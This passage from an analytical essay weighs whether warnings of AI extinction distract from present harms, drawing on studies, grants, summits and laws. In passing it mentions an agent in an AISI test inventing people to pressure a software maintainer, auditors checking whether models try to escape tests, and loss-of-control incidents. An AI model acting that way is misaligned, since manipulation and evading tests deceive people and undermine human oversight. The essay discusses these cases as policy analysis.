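Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth than talk of extinction, since it attracted investors and also made people worry about where AI was heading. Swoboda and colleagues add that new investment could also pay for work on present harms, but this reply is weaker because investors mostly pay companies to build and sell models.

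Executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 statement. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated discussion of their industries, usually by playing down the dangers, so executives' prominence probably owes more to their wealth and power than to talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that AI companies' push for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but they would expect any profitable industry to push for it.

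They found little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. Their example is Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who in February 2024 called biased and historically false images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This evidence is now out of date, because by autumn 2026 future catastrophe was a large part of what Anthropic told the public and its investors. But companies differ on this. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, both complained that people talked too much about existential risk, which counts against the idea that such talk suits technology companies in general.

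Swoboda and colleagues point to California as evidence that politicians still act on present harms. Governor Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophic harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 because he thought it held the industry back, not to focus on extinction.

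This reconstruction makes the argument too easy to defeat. The first premise is false if any one of the four effects is missing, but critics need to establish only one of them to show that some distraction occurs. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are likely. For example, removing biased material from training data might make a model fairer without helping to prevent a takeover, so a company with one safety team would have to choose.

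The reconstruction also leaves out a simpler mechanism, competition for limited resources and attention. In a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can't study everything, and people tend to focus on whatever others are focusing on, so making extinction by AI a global priority must take resources from something else. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but gets little money because problems such as the switch to clean energy are more pressing. They object only to ranking extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war, not to continuing research on it. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so people with an interest in the outcome have written on both sides.

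Critics are right that attention is limited, but this doesn't show that attention to extinction comes at the expense of AI's present harms. A legislator who spends time on extinction risk might take it from tax policy instead. Worry about one danger of a technology can also make people more alert to its other dangers, as fear of a nuclear meltdown might lead them to ask about ordinary leaks.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

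BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes how attention to extinction might distract a person from present harms. Misinformation and lost privacy look trivial next to annihilation, so the person might think, "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" AlgorithmWatch similarly observes that the danger in the pessimists' scenario "dwarfs the significance of all other problems".

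Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All of them came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for gender and political views.

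One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits. Each participant in these groups saw five headlines with short introductions, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

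The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Question about immediate harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
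|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Could AI cause them? (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How significant would they be? (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 is statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and it goes against the distraction argument. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, that many tests would produce about 3.5 false positives on average (69 × 0.05) even if the headlines had no effect.

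The fall of 0.42 deserves more attention than the article's confident title suggests. It comes from the question closest to the worry raised in BMJ that present harms look trivial, and it narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold (p = 0.051). But the third experiment repeated the question with more people and found a slight rise. Its p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely, at least among Americans. Half of the participants in the second experiment were British, and nobody has repeated the test in Britain alone.

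In the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They also rated both kinds of harm about equally significant, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. The scale stopped at ten, so someone who gave job losses a nine had almost no room to rate extinction higher.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about news coverage, because the extinction group read five more headlines than the control group without having to give anything up, whereas a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page leaves another story off it. An editor or a legislator can also be as worried about bias as ever and still spend the week on extinction.

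In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", because the experiments did not measure what editors, funders or regulators do.

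Extinction may not hold the public's attention very well. The concern in BMJ's article is that catastrophe "sells too well", but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction messages have failed to mobilise people for long. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction would serve their own cause by talking about present harms. The test took place before Coxon's resignation drew more than 150 million views, though people can read a post without acting on it.

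### Summits, grants and newspapers

The critics' best evidence concerns institutions. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers on the harms of foundation models, the large general systems that other AI products build on. They sorted the harms into 14 categories, including bias, misinformation and overdependence on AI. They argue that two international efforts of 2023, the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, neglected this research in favour of technical safety and speculative catastrophes, a mismatch they call a "visibility gap". They add that marginalised communities suffer most from AI and have little say in decisions about it.

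The review supports half of this claim. It shows that by 2023 researchers had written a great deal about present harms, although many of the papers had not been peer reviewed. But it covered only academic literature, so it did not measure how the summits divided their time.

The UK summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, fits the complaint. Three of its four discussions about risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth with threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle misinformation, bias and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues think this focus is normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits discuss global warming rather than air pollution. Time at a summit is limited, so one subject can push out another. But without the alarm about extinction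 that spring, Britain might not have held the summit at all, so even its one discussion of fairness might not have happened.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, and welcomes this for now because resources are limited. In Britain, the House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation.

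*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that warning but objects that neither side pays enough attention to poorer countries. It mentions Kenya, where misinformation campaigns were a serious problem before language models appeared. *AI and the falling sky* adds that worry about extinction by AI can draw attention away from existential risks unrelated to AI. If so, people who work on the risks from pandemics or nuclear weapons may lose the most.

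Grants are easier to count than attention. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 for five years. In August 2023, a few months after warnings of extinction made the front pages, it gave the group $1.33 million for three years, almost four times as much per year. It also increased its yearly support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. So the warnings did not quickly ruin these groups' finances. But funders take months to change direction, a few grants from 2023 are weak evidence about 2026, and nobody knows what the groups would have received without the warnings.

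Swoboda and colleagues also cite Google searches, which suggest that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew after the warnings. This is weak evidence, because interest in AI as a whole was growing at the time. The warnings could have slowed the growth of interest in AI ethics without reversing it.

Press coverage is just as hard to interpret. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues say that English-language media amplified the story of catastrophe throughout 2023, and Hoes and Gilardi accept that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. To prove displacement, someone would also have to show that newspapers ran fewer stories about bias or surveillance as a result. By 2026, stories were often hard to classify. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, harmed a company and may also have been an early loss of control.

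### What the laws cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 US federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. A language model recorded which of 24 risks each document addressed and in how much detail. Security, reliability and failures of governance came up more often than most other risks. The documents rarely addressed environmental damage, the devaluation of human effort, or the dangers of many AI agents interacting, which is what went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026. Most documents that mentioned a risk gave it no more than a few sentences.

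This partly supports the complaint by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that officials focus more on technical safety than on social harm. But technical safety covers more than extinction risk, since a hospital needs reliable software whether or not superintelligence arrives. The count also leaves out general laws that apply to AI use, such as those against discrimination at work. And because it combines six years of documents, it can't show whether priorities changed after the warnings of 2023.

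Hung and colleagues compared the documents with the views of 272 experts, whose ratings appear in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts expected the most severe harm over the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The list includes concerns from both camps. Critics of the industry have warned for years about false information and concentrated power, while people who fear extinction worry more about dangerous capabilities.

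Several recent laws can be sorted by the harms they address:

| Law | Present harms | Catastrophic or existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | bans social scoring and most emotion recognition at work; regulates AI in hiring, credit and policing | makes developers of the most powerful general models assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including problems of control |
| Illinois HB 3773 (2024) | discrimination by AI in employment | – |
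| US Take It Down Act (2025) | intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones | – |
| Illinois HB 1806 (2025) | AI that offers therapy in place of a licensed professional | – |
| California SB 53 (2025) | – | safety plans and incident reports for the most advanced models |
| California SB 243 (2025) | companion chatbots that endanger users, especially children and suicidal people | – |

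These examples show that legislatures can act on both kinds of risk, though they are not a full count. Newsom signed the two California laws about two weeks apart. The laws don't rule out a trade-off, because a legislature that had not considered extinction might have passed more or stricter laws against present harms.

Europe's 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring until December 2027 or later, although the duties on powerful general models had applied since August 2025. The European Commission had proposed the delay because technical standards were late and businesses complained about the cost, not because fear of extinction had displaced concern about present harms. The same amendments added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

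### Where the two agendas agree and conflict

Some measures would help with both kinds of harm. An outside auditor with good access to a model can check whether it rejects women's job applications and whether it tries to escape a test. But the two checks need different specialists, and whoever writes the auditor's instructions decides which one gets done.

SB 53 requires reports of safety incidents, such as a dangerous loss of control, while the EU's definition of a serious incident also includes violations of fundamental rights, so it can cover a biased hiring system.

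Liability makes companies pay for damage their AI causes. It compensates people whom AI harms now and gives companies a reason to be careful with more powerful systems. But nobody could sue after human extinction, so liability can reduce that risk only by making companies avoid smaller accidents that might lead to it.

Price argues that governments should deal with near and distant risks together because early decisions limit later ones. For example, a regulator that learns to inspect hiring software will already have staff and legal powers if it later needs to inspect something more dangerous. He calls the recent polarisation between the two camps itself an unnecessary distraction.

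The two sides find it harder to cooperate on open release, where they often want opposite things. A company that releases a model openly publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can run the model and change it. Richards and colleagues warn that restricting open release to prevent a loss of control could make AI less transparent and help monopolies. People who fear catastrophe reply that anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model and that nobody can recall it. A rule that applied only to highly capable models would leave most open models unrestricted, but it would still restrict the ones that matter most to both sides.

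Licensing the most powerful models could invite regulatory capture, and it would do little about harm from weaker ones. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly said that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive. For example, a bad facial recognition program can lead police to arrest the wrong person. A halt to training larger models would also leave that program in use. It could also protect companies whose products are already on sale, although some workers would welcome the delay.

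When the agendas conflict, the right choice depends on the size of the existential risk. Hospitals postpone routine operations during an epidemic, and few people call the epidemic a distraction. If the chance of extinction within ten years is 10%, as Hubinger believes, it would be reasonable to give some present harms less attention. If the chance is one in a million, even a few hearings on it may be too many. Two people can therefore agree about how much attention has shifted and still disagree about whether the shift is a distraction.

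### How present harms could feed a larger disaster

Some researchers try to avoid choosing between present harms and existential risk by arguing that present harms make an existential catastrophe more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use the term "risk factor" for something that would not destroy humanity by itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead them to use nuclear or biological weapons.

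They describe several ways in which existing AI could be a risk factor without ever becoming superintelligent:

- Governments that fear falling behind in AI may neglect safety and stop cooperating, which makes war more likely.
- Technology companies can become so powerful that governments have trouble regulating them. In February 2021, when Australia planned to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site.
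- AI surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens. Permanent dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe on the definition Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use.

They also discuss how AI affects the information people rely on. For instance, if false claims spread during a pandemic, fewer people might accept a vaccine. If this raised the chance of the pandemic killing everyone from 1% to 1.2%, stopping the false claims would save 16 million lives in expectation (0.002 × 8 billion), in addition to the people who would have died because of those claims even without extinction.

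These numbers are invented, and the argument depends heavily on the real ones. Almost any social problem leaves humanity a little less able to cope with disaster, so without an estimate of how much less, the argument could make almost anything an existential priority. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their claim a hypothesis. It seems plausible for arms races and false information, but much less so for copyright.

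Richards and colleagues argue, more practically, that people who learn to recognise scams run by AI today will be harder for a more capable AI to manipulate. The agent that invented people to pressure a software maintainer in AISI's July test was using an old fraudster's trick, which failed. Brauner and Chan also argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 *Time* article, that work on current problems could help prevent extinction.

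This overlap has limits, because making a hiring tool fair doesn't show anyone how to control a system more intelligent than its makers. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, solving every present harm would do little to reduce the main danger.

### An experiment with legislators

Researchers can use Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 as a fairly easy test of whether attention to extinction crowds out present harms. Few people outside Anthropic could have known the date in advance, so researchers can compare the number of news stories, hearings and bills about bias, surveillance and jobs in the months before and after it. But so much else happened in AI that autumn that they would have trouble isolating the effect of his warning.

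An experiment with American state legislators would give a clearer answer. There are about 7,400 of them, and their bills are public. For one full legislative session, researchers could give each legislator monthly expert briefings on a randomly assigned subject: extinction by AI, present harms from AI, or something unrelated, such as water supply. They would count how many legislators in each group sponsored a bill against present harms from AI.

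If fewer legislators sponsored such a bill in the extinction group than in the water group, talk of extinction would be crowding out attention to present harms. If more did, concern would be spreading from one kind of risk to the other. The group briefed on present harms would show whether briefings affect legislators at all. If everybody ignored the briefings, finding no difference between the other two groups would mean little. With about 2,460 legislators in each group, a fifth of whom would normally sponsor such a bill, the experiment could reliably detect a change of about three percentage points.

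Legislators talk to one another, so researchers would also need to give every legislator in some states the same briefing and compare results between states. A foundation could run a smaller version by randomly choosing which briefing each grant officer reads before dividing a fixed budget. The officers would face a choice that participants in the Zurich experiments never did, because every dollar for one kind of work would leave less for another.
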